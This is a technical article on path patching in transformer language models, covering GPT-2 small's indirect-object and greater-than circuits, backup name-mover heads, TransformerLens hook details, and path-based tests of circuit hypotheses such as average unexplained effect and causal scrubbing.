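Replacing the sender's output also changes the divisor that layer normalisation applies to the stream. Wang and colleagues recompute this divisor. An alternative is to keep the divisor from pass B, so that the replacement changes only the sender's own term.

Suppose a receiver's weights read 2 units from the sender and 6 from everything else, and the normalisation divisor is 4, so the receiver's input is 8/4 = 2. In the counterfactual, the sender contributes nothing, and the spread of the stream shrinks so that the divisor becomes 3. Recomputing the normalisation gives an input of 6/3 = 2, the same as before, so the sender seems to have no effect. Keeping the original divisor gives 6/4 = 1.5. One head among many will seldom change the divisor this much, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever the sender's output is large.

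Recomputing gives the input that the receiver would compute from the changed stream. Freezing isolates the sender's term and makes the shift in the receiver's input linear. The better choice depends on whether the claim is about the model's response or the content of the sender's signal. Reports of results should state which was used.

TransformerLens version 3 wraps a model's existing code and adds "hooks", points where the user can read or overwrite an activation. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists hooks before and after each normalisation, and gives `hook_scale`, a name from older versions, as an alias for the normalisation's whole output vector. Restoring that vector from pass B would restore the receiver's entire input and erase the patch. An experimenter can detect this mistake from the stored tensor's shape, because a divisor is one number per token position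 and the normalised stream has hundreds.

A similar problem arises with the separate copies of the stream that TransformerLens offers for a head's query, key and value inputs, which let a user patch each input alone. TransformerLens makes these copies after the normalisation, whereas its optional hook on an MLP layer's input comes before. A user must therefore put a raw difference between two sender outputs through the scaling step before adding it to one of the copies. For the four-pass algorithm, it is simpler to record and replace the query itself. This gives the same result, since a query depends only on its input, and it takes 64 numbers per position in GPT-2 small instead of 768.

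Version 3 also leaves the normalisation's learned scaling in place when it loads a model. Earlier versions folded it into the neighbouring weights by default, and a compatibility mode still does, according to TransformerLens. Folding does not change the model's output, but it does change some internal activations, so all four passes have to use the same setting.

### Heads that share keys and values

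In GPT-2, every head has its own query, key and value. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one key and one value at each position. In a layer with 32 heads and 8 sets of keys and values, for example, four heads share each set.

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) lists the library's code for such layers, which computes 32 queries but only 8 keys and 8 values at each position. The hooks on keys and values run before the code copies each key and value to the four heads in its group. Replacing a query therefore affects one head, but replacing a key or a value affects all four. An experimenter can still patch each sender head separately, because each head has its own attention weights and output.

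The option `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` gives each of the 32 heads separate keys and values before the hooks run. This doesn't change the unpatched model's output, but it lets the experimenter replace the key for one head without changing it for the other three heads that share it.

In an ordinary run, those four heads always receive the same keys. Giving them different keys is still a valid path-specific intervention, for the same reason that the four-path example can give *m* = 0 to the receiver and *m* = 4 to the output. The shared key is one node with edges to four heads, and ungrouping lets the experimenter patch some of those edges and not others. Patching the shared key measures its effect through all four heads together, which may differ from the sum of the four separate effects.

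## What path patching found in GPT-2's circuits

One run of the four-pass algorithm tests one sender against one set of receivers. Wang and colleagues turned it into a search by starting at the output of GPT-2 small and working backwards. They first tested every head as a sender, with the final residual stream as the receiver. They then made the heads with the largest effects the new receivers and looked for earlier heads that influenced them, repeating this until they reached heads that detect the repeated name. After each round, they studied the new heads' attention patterns and ran further experiments to find out what they did.

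### From the output back to the names

In the first round, replacing the direct signal from 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the output greatly lowered the logit difference. Replacing the signal from 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it, so these two heads normally reduce it. All five heads attend mainly to the recipient's name. To see what they do with a name, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the name's position, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For the first three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads name-movers. The other two heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these "negative name-movers" make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

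The receivers in the second round were the name-movers' queries at the final "to". Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a clear effect. These are the S-inhibition heads, which keep the name-movers' attention on "Mary" instead of the first "John".

This result depended on patching the query separately. If a node patch of head 8.6 lowered the logit difference, the head might be adding "Mary" directly to the output or supplying information that the name-movers copy. Patching only the query rules out both explanations, so the S-inhibition heads must help determine which name the name-movers copy.

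In the third round, the receivers were the inputs of the S-inhibition heads. Patching their queries had no significant effect, and their values at the second "John" mattered most. Four heads contributed to these values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here they attend from the second "John" to "went". Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is similar but more diffuse.

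The induction heads attend to "went" because the key at "went" encodes the preceding token. The fourth round tested which heads influence that key and identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the preceding token. The induction heads' queries again showed no significant effect.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads matters by removing it from the finished circuit. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This deletes information about particular names but keeps what the prompts have in common. The intact circuit had a logit difference of 2.62 in these tests.

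| Receiver in the search | Heads found | Group | Circuit's logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | name-movers | 2.11 |
| Final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 | negative name-movers | 4.07 |
| Queries of the name-movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
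| Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | induction heads | 0.97 |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | previous-token heads | 1.31 |

Results elsewhere in the paper imply a logit difference of 3.10 for the intact circuit. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so these numbers are more useful for comparing the groups than as exact effects. The circuit hardly prefers "Mary" to "John" without the S-inhibition heads, but it keeps about four fifths of its preference without the name-movers, which write the answer.

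### Backup name-movers

The full model depends on the name-movers even less. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of them from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the first round of path patching on the model without these heads. Several heads that had contributed little before now had the largest direct effects. The negative name-movers' effects had become less negative, and one of these heads, 10.7, now supported the correct answer.

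Eight of the newly important heads had an effect above 2% and did not belong to any other group. Wang and colleagues called them backup name-movers and added them to the circuit, which brought it to 26 heads. They described the 2% threshold as arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name-movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the last two attend mainly to the giver. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the backups result from dropout, a technique that randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so trains the model to work even when parts are missing.

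*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6 in the intact model attends strongly to the recipient's name, with a weight of 0.29, but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Removing the name-movers raises that contribution to 0.21.

The first round of the search could not have revealed these backups because it freezes every head except the sender, so a backup head cannot respond when a name-mover's output changes. The backup's own effect, measured separately, is small because the name-movers are still working. The large direct effects of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 correctly measure what these heads add to the output, but they greatly overstate what the model would lose without them.

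For example, if *y* = max(*a*, *b*) and both inputs are 3, replacing either one with 0 leaves *y* at 3, and only replacing both lowers it to 0. A search that changes one route at a time would find no effect from either input. Testing combinations would solve this, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already had a good reason to remove a particular set of three.

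Compensation can also affect the later rounds, but differently. When the receiver is a name-mover's query, pass D recomputes all the heads after it, including backups in layers 10 and 11. If these heads make up for some of the loss, the measured effect underestimates how much the S-inhibition heads influence the name-mover. Effects from the first and second rounds are therefore not directly comparable, even though both are changes in the same logit difference.

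### Separating position from identity

Path patching had shown where the S-inhibition heads send their signal, but not what the signal contains. It could make the name-movers avoid the name "John" wherever it occurs (a token signal), or avoid the position of the first "John" whatever name is there (a position signal).

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. Replacing both names with random ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, preserves the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal. Making Mary the giver inverts both. Combining these changes gives six cases.

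This experiment uses node patching again, because the later name-movers, negative name-movers and backups depend on the earlier ones. The drawback is that the result also includes anything the S-inhibition heads do through other routes.

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results with a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *token*,

where *position* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *token* is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted.

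| Token signal | Original position: measured | Original position: formula | Inverted position: measured | Inverted position: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 3.30 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Random | 2.45 | 2.31 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. When the position signal is inverted, the model prefers "John" even if the token signal is correct. The formula underestimates all six cases, by about 0.28 on average, so a constant term would improve the fit, but the effects of the two signals are still roughly additive.

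The position signal appears to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing only the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore seem to pass on a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name. Adding text before the sentence made no difference, which suggests the pointer is relative, something like "this many tokens back". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode it.

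### How well the circuit explains the model

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. One of them, *faithfulness*, compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a much smaller "naïve" circuit, with no backup or negative name-movers and only two induction and two duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. The negative heads lower the logit difference, so leaving them out can bring a circuit closer to the model's total even though it is a less complete description of what the model does.

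*Completeness* is meant to detect such omissions. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should affect both equally. The incompleteness score for a set of heads is the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's after that set is removed from both. The 26-head circuit had low scores when the sets were random or consisted of a whole group, but the naïve circuit did not.

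Wang and colleagues then searched for the worst case by building sets of heads to remove. At each step, they drew ten random candidates and added the one whose removal increased the gap most. Scores reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, and the naïve circuit did about equally badly. One set contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three different groups, so it did not clearly show what the circuit was missing.

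The third criterion, *minimality*, is that every head in the circuit contributes something. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, with those removed, removing the head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Some heads barely passed; for 9.0 and 11.9, the logit difference changed from 0.45 to 0.41.

They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Errors increased as predicted, but the model still chose the correct name most of the time, which an algorithm that only discards repeated names could not do.

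Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the evaluation, which averages out every path outside the circuit. The circuit includes a path to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", while in the full model these heads can also respond to the second "Mary". In the circuit, they therefore always point to the wrong name, and the S-inhibition heads always suppress it. When the researchers searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the same heads,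 with some additional edges from the input. The original circuit's edges overlapped with those of the new circuits by 92% and 85%. The list of heads therefore held up well, but the account of how they find the recipient was too simple.

### Greater-than and paths through MLP layers

All of these experiments leave the MLP layers in place, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied a task in which the MLP layers do most of the computation. GPT-2 small reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones, and the model averages 81.7%.

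In the counterfactual sentences, the start year ends in "01". A component that receives this input tends to favour any year after 01, including years that are too early for the original sentence.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a node, so it kept its original value unless it was on a chosen path. They again began the search at the output, and found that MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on it. They then took MLP 11 as the receiver, which depended mostly on the three MLP layers before it.

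From there, each step had to cover more than one path. A signal that enters MLP 10 can go straight to the output or pass through MLP 11 first. To find out what MLP 10 depends on, Hanna and colleagues therefore patched two paths at once for each candidate component C:

- C → MLP 10 → output
- C → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → output

They repeated the search for MLP 9 and MLP 8. A signal entering MLP 8 can go through or around each of the three later MLP layers, which gives eight routes. The search showed that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1 and MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. The heads in the greater-than circuit attend from the end of the sentence to the start year and copy it forward.

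Separating the paths also showed a division of labour between the MLP layers:

| Layer | Drop in performance, direct path to the output | Drop in performance, paths through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

The two columns correspond to the separate drops of 4 and 3 for *m* in the four-path example, where a node patch would give only the combined drop of 7. For GPT-2, the separate results suggest that MLP 8 mainly prepares information for later layers, while MLP 10 acts mostly on the output. Consistent with this, the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, but those of MLP 8 do not show this pattern.

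Hanna and colleagues also patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons. Most had almost no effect. None of the important neurons computes "greater than" alone, but the summed outputs of the top ten roughly do.

To test the circuit, the researchers gave the original input only to the paths inside it and the "01" input to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's. With the inputs reversed, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave most of the probability to invalid years. The circuit also carried over to some other prompts, including a few where it produces errors. For example, when a sentence gives the year something ended and asks when it started, GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year.

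### Reuse in GPT-2 medium

A circuit would be more useful if the model used it for more than one task. Merullo and colleagues looked for such reuse in GPT-2 medium. They first repeated the backward search on the indirect-object task and found the same kinds of heads in the same arrangement as in GPT-2 small. Head 19.1 behaved differently from the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name. It attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", the wrong name. This helps the model, and 19.1 had the largest direct effect of all heads.

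The second task was Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Counterfactual prompts ask about a different object. The same search found largely the same heads. The main difference is that three "content gatherer" heads replace the S-inhibition heads and pass the name-movers information about which object the question is about. The name-movers then copy the colour. With the top 2% of heads counted at each stage, 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit (78%) were in both. By comparison, only 3 of the 18 components in GPT-2 medium's Greater-than circuit were also in the indirect-object circuit.

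GPT-2 medium answers 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, though it always names one of the three colours. The S-inhibition heads are active on this task, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes.

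This intervention cannot improve the model in practice, because the experimenter has to know which colours are wrong. That knowledge also makes part of the gain unsurprising. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to help, and doing so raised accuracy to 78.1% by itself. The S-inhibition heads provide better evidence. Intervening on them without 19.1 raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the name-movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

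The two tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. Five heads were in both sets in GPT-2 Large, and none were in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads in both models copied names or colours. Larger models may have more heads that can do the same job, in which case counting shared heads would underestimate how similar two circuits are.

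### Larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its circuits are now mainly historical reference cases. More recent studies have applied the same backward search to models with billions of parameters.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The prompt lists the object in each of three boxes, describes a swap of two boxes' contents, and ends with a question about what one of the three boxes contains. A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it processes the swap, or it could work out which original box to look in only when it reaches the question.

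Oh and Demberg searched backwards in five rounds, patching queries in some rounds and values in others. In each round, they tested every head on 100 prompts and kept a fixed number of heads, those whose patching most reduced the probability of the correct object. They then pruned heads that contributed less than 1%. In Gemma 2 9B, this left 38 of 672 heads, which chose the correct object in 89% of new examples. The full model scored 100%, while random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. Pruning removed every head found in the fifth round, so the final circuit needed at most four rounds of search.

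Patching the queries separately helped here too, by suggesting that one group of heads influences where the answer-copying heads look. To test this, Oh and Demberg replaced the group's attention pattern with the one from a prompt whose answer was at a different position. The logit of the object at that position in the original prompt rose by 6.79. When the other prompt had different objects but the same positions, the logit of its answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore seem to pass on a location rather than an object, much like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2. Together with earlier experiments on where the information travels, this supports the view that the model applies the swap only when it reaches the question.

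Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, give another reason for caution about counting shared heads. They used path patching in CodeLlama-13B to compare the circuit for an object that is in a box from the start with the circuit for an object that someone puts there later. The earliest group of heads differed almost completely between the two circuits. Yet when they patched heads from one circuit to the other, one group at a time, patching this group gave the highest accuracy, so different heads in the same model can evidently perform the same function.

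Researchers have also applied the method to hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studies how one such model, Nemotron-H, looks up information in its prompt. The researchers first made a change that altered the lookup and recorded how it affected every attention head in layer 40. They then ran the unmodified prompt and inserted the recorded changes for only eight selected heads. These eight reproduced about 96% of the effect, more than any of 63 random sets of eight heads from the same layer.

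## Testing a claim about a set of paths

Each search in GPT-2 produced a circuit, and the researchers then needed a separate way to check whether it accounted for the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into such a check by extending Wang and colleagues' head-to-head algorithm to any number of paths from input to output. The researcher lists the "important" paths that supposedly produce a behaviour, then runs the model with the original input along these paths and the counterfactual input along all the others. If the list is right, the output should not change.

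Instead of patching one route and looking for a large effect, as in a search, an experimenter testing a list of paths patches everything outside the list, which may be most of the model, and looks for no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave this test a general definition and a score. Their hypotheses also include a dataset, because a path can be irrelevant on one set of prompts and essential on another. Hanna and colleagues tested their greater-than circuit in much the same way.

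### A copy of the input for every path

Sending different inputs along different paths is awkward in an ordinary graph, where each component has a single output that all later components read. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this with an operation they call "treeify". It copies a node whose output goes to several later nodes, along with everything upstream of it, so that each later node has its own copy. Repeating this until no node has more than one outgoing edge turns the graph into a tree, in which every path starts from its own copy of the input.

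In the four-path example, *m* feeds both *r* and *y*, so treeify makes two copies of *m*. The sender *s* feeds both copies of *m* and also *r* and *y* directly, so there are four copies of *s*. The output becomes

*y* = *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + max(0, *s*₃ + 2*s*₄ − 3).

Here *s*₁ belongs to the path *s*→*y*, *s*₂ to *s*→*m*→*y*, *s*₃ to *s*→*r*→*y* and *s*₄ to *s*→*m*→*r*→*y*. When all four copies have the same value, this is the original network. Setting some copies to the counterfactual value of 0 and leaving the rest at 2 reproduces all the earlier patching results:

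| Copies set to 0 | Experiment | *y* | Drop in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | path *s*→*y* | 7 | 2 |
| *s*₂ | path *s*→*m*→*y* | 5 | 4 |
| *s*₃ | path *s*→*r*→*y* | 7 | 2 |
| *s*₄ | path *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* | 6 | 3 |
| *s*₃ and *s*₄ | effect of *s* through *r*, with *m* as an MLP layer | 6 | 3 |
| *s*₁ and *s*₂ | direct effect of *s* on *y*, with *m* as an MLP layer | 3 | 6 |
| *s*₂ and *s*₄ | node patch of *m* | 2 | 7 |
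| all four | node patch of *s* | 0 | 9 |

A full tree for GPT-2 small would need about 3 × 10²² copies of the input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves treeified tests out of its comparison of methods because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the software rarely has to build the whole tree. With only two inputs, many of the copies compute the same thing; in the example, *m* is always either 4 or 0. The software can therefore compute each distinct value once and store it, so the amount of computation depends on how many different mixtures of the two inputs a hypothesis requires at each component.

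### Why the unimportant paths share one counterfactual

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same counterfactual input for all unimportant paths rather than drawing a new one for each, partly because this lets the software reuse stored values.

Using the same counterfactual input across paths also keeps the model closer to its normal operation. Suppose three components compute the same function *f*, and a later component takes their average. If all three receive the counterfactual *x*′, the average is *f*(*x*′), which the later component could also receive in an ordinary run. If they receive three different counterfactuals, the average may not correspond to any real input, and the rest of the model may respond to it in unusual ways.

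Sharing the counterfactual also makes the result less sensitive to how finely the researcher divides the model. If someone splits an unimportant component into two parts that add up to it, the patched parts still add up to the whole component's output on *x*′, which generally isn't true if each part gets a separate counterfactual.

Finally, some paths cancel each other. A component may learn to erase information from the residual stream by adding roughly −*x* where the stream already contains *x*. Patching either path alone changes the output. Patching both with the same counterfactual gives *x*′ − *x*′ = 0, just as the original gives *x* − *x* = 0, so the two paths together count as unimportant on inputs where the component erases *x*. Patching them with two different counterfactuals would leave a difference.

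### Average unexplained effect

A list of paths in a real model almost never preserves the output exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far it falls short. Let *G*(*x*) be the model's output on the original input *x*. Let *G*_H(*x*, *x*′) be the output when the important paths carry *x* and the others carry *x*′. A function δ measures how much two outputs differ, for example by their absolute difference. The average unexplained effect of a hypothesis *H* is

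AUE(*H*) = average of δ(*G*(*x*), *G*_H(*x*, *x*′)) over pairs of inputs.

To put this on a scale, they compare it with the average total effect (ATE), the result of replacing the whole input:

ATE = average of δ(*G*(*x*), *G*(*x*′))

proportion explained = (1 − AUE/ATE) × 100%.

The proportion explained is 100% when every path is listed as important and 0% when none is. In the four-path example, the ATE is 9. Listing only *s*→*y* and *s*→*m*→*y* as important gives *y* = 6, so the AUE is 3 and the proportion explained is 67%. Listing only *s*→*r*→*y* gives *y* = 0 and explains nothing, because *s* cannot bring the receiver above its threshold without *m*. Patching that path alone still lowers *y* by 2, so a path can contribute to the output without explaining any of it by itself.

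The score can also be negative. Suppose one path contributes 10 to an output, another contributes −9, and both contribute 0 on the counterfactual. The original output is 1, but a hypothesis that leaves out the second path gives 10. The AUE is then nine times the ATE, so the proportion explained is −800%.

When the correct next token is known, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often use the model's loss on that token as the output. A hypothesis then doesn't have to explain paths that only move probability among the wrong tokens. But a model that is usually right and very confident has an enormous loss when it sees the wrong input. This inflates the ATE, so even a poor hypothesis can score nearly 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess in such cases.

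### What induction heads depend on

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. For example, GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". If a later sentence starts with "N", the model can find the first "N" and predict "athan".

In the simplest account, from Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head and an induction head work together, as they do in the indirect-object circuit. This lets the induction head attend from the second "N" to "athan" and copy "athan" to the output.

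The model in the study has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The researchers used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They measured the loss on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts outside the model's training data. They tested only paths through the two induction heads and kept the original input on all other paths. Replacing everything that passed through these heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, and they counted a change of this size as 0% explained.

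The simplest account amounts to one claim about each input of the induction heads:

- The value at "athan" depends only on the token there, which the head reads directly from the embedding.
- The query at the second "N" also depends only on the token there, again read directly.
- The key at "athan" depends only on head 0.0.

Tested one at a time, these claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%. The researchers then added paths in three steps:

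| Important paths | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Simplest account | 28.2% |
| Plus the same nearby tokens read through all the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus a window of three tokens for the query and key | 55.2% |
| Plus the token at the attended position for head 1.5's key | 73.5% |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. To that extent, the output of such a head is a fixed transformation of the current token, so an induction head could learn to read the token from there as well as from the embedding. The researchers therefore added these paths first, which raised the score for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%. For the key, they allowed paths through all the first-layer heads, but only from the token immediately before "athan". The score hardly changed, at 55.8%, which suggested that the key also depends on earlier tokens.

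Some first-layer heads, 0.6 in particular, attend to several recent tokens. An induction head could use them to look for an earlier place where the last two or three tokens occurred together, not just the last one. A window of three tokens was the shortest that worked well, and it raised the joint score for the query and key from 52.5% to 59.5%.

To find out what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual texts and kept the sign of the change in loss, which shows where the patched model does better or worse than the original. One text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction and therefore has a lower loss on "Jazz", but it tends to have a higher loss on repeated names, such as the second "Newport".

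The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior, which they call parroting. The head makes words from earlier in the text more likely to occur again, whatever came before them. Parroting requires the head's key to contain the token at its own position, not just the tokens before it. Adding the paths that carry this token to the key produced the increase from 55.2% to 73.5%.

A comparison of two subsets of tokens supports this interpretation. On tokens where induction is likely to help, the three-token hypothesis left an average loss difference of 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, explaining about 76% of the baseline. On less common words that had already occurred in the text, it left 0.777 against 1.444, explaining about 46%. The same calculation on the full dataset gives 44%, but the paper reports 55.2% elsewhere, so the contrast between the subsets is more informative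 than the exact values.

Much of the original shortfall therefore came from the heads doing something other than induction. If the researchers had tested only prompts with an obvious repeated sequence, they would probably have had a higher score and might have missed the parroting. The final version still left about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### Number prompts and other kinds of corruption

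The choice of counterfactual determines what a test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number or a round one. To find the heads that use N, they patched all paths through one head at a time, using the same prompt with a different number as the counterfactual, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed.

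The researchers compared path patching with setting each head's output to zero and with adding random noise to the input. Path patching picked out fewer heads than noise did. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Giving heads 5.6 and 6.1, for example, a noisy input lowered this to 82.5% and 83.9% respectively, but giving them a different number left it at 88.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suggest that both heads help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, whatever the number is. Replacing one number with another preserves that information, but noise can destroy it.

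Zeros and noise can also put later heads in states that never occur on real text, so some of the extra heads may be artefacts. The researchers did not know the true mechanism, so they could not say which method was more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, treating only heads 9.1 and 8.8 as important recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and doing the same with eight heads recovered 98.0%. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 are also in Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit, which is reassuring because the two tasks are closely related.

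### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests which routes carry relevant information but not what that information is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a more general method that tests both. The researcher draws a small graph of the proposed interpretation and matches its nodes to parts of the model. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each important activation with one from another input for which the interpretation gives the same value, and unimportant activations with those from random inputs. If the interpretation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

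Suppose the hypothesis is that the receiver in the four-path example only signals whether *s* is greater than 1. If the possible inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the algorithm may exchange the receiver's value on 0 with its value on 1. Both are 0, so *y* doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. If 3 is also a possible input, the algorithm may exchange the receiver's value on 3, which is 6, with its value on 2, which is 3. This changes *y* by 3, and the hypothesis fails. A false interpretation can therefore pass when the dataset is too narrow. Path patching could not test this hypothesis because it can only specify whether *s*→*r*→*y* and *s*→*m*→*r*→*y* matter.

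More specific hypotheses allow more replacements and usually score lower. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One claim identified three heads that inform the output, and two others described how those heads get their information. Combining the first claim with one of the others recovered 88% of the model's performance, combining it with the other recovered 84%, and combining all three recovered 72%. The test of all three used as many as 51 different inputs in a single run. Path patching needs only two, so it takes less compute.

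It is unclear how high a score should be. In a later comment, one of the developers of causal scrubbing regretted assuming that the percentages were easy to interpret. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a score of 20% or 50% could mean either that it missed many small factors or that it was mostly wrong. The developer proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise say they have not shown how the average unexplained effect relates to any practical use. The 73.5% for induction is therefore good evidence that the final hypothesis is better than the simplest account, but not that it is good enough for any particular purpose.

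### Sufficient paths and missing paths

A list of paths can get a perfect score and still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. With five voters, a hypothesis that lists any three has an average unexplained effect of zero, because those three votes settle the outcome whatever the other two do. All ten possible sets of three therefore score 100%.

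Reversing the test does not reveal the problem either. If the three listed voters receive the counterfactual and the other two keep the original input, the outcome follows the counterfactual, as it should if only those three mattered. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same component from the circuit and from the full model, reveals the problem. When one listed voter receives the counterfactual, the full model still has four original votes and its answer stays the same, but the circuit has only two and its answer changes.

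The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small resemble the unlisted voters, since a circuit can do well without them as long as the name-movers work. More generally, the role of the heads outside a circuit can depend on whether the circuit is intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the heads outside the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already replaced the circuit. A test that always leaves the listed paths intact can detect only the first effect.

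### Errors that cancel

Averaging over prompts before comparing results can also hide a problem. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and patching the unimportant paths reverses these values. The average loss is 2 both before and after patching, so a comparison of averages shows no effect. The average unexplained effect is 2, because it takes the absolute difference for each prompt before averaging. Causal scrubbing usually compares averages, as does Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87%, so errors on different prompts could partly cancel in both.

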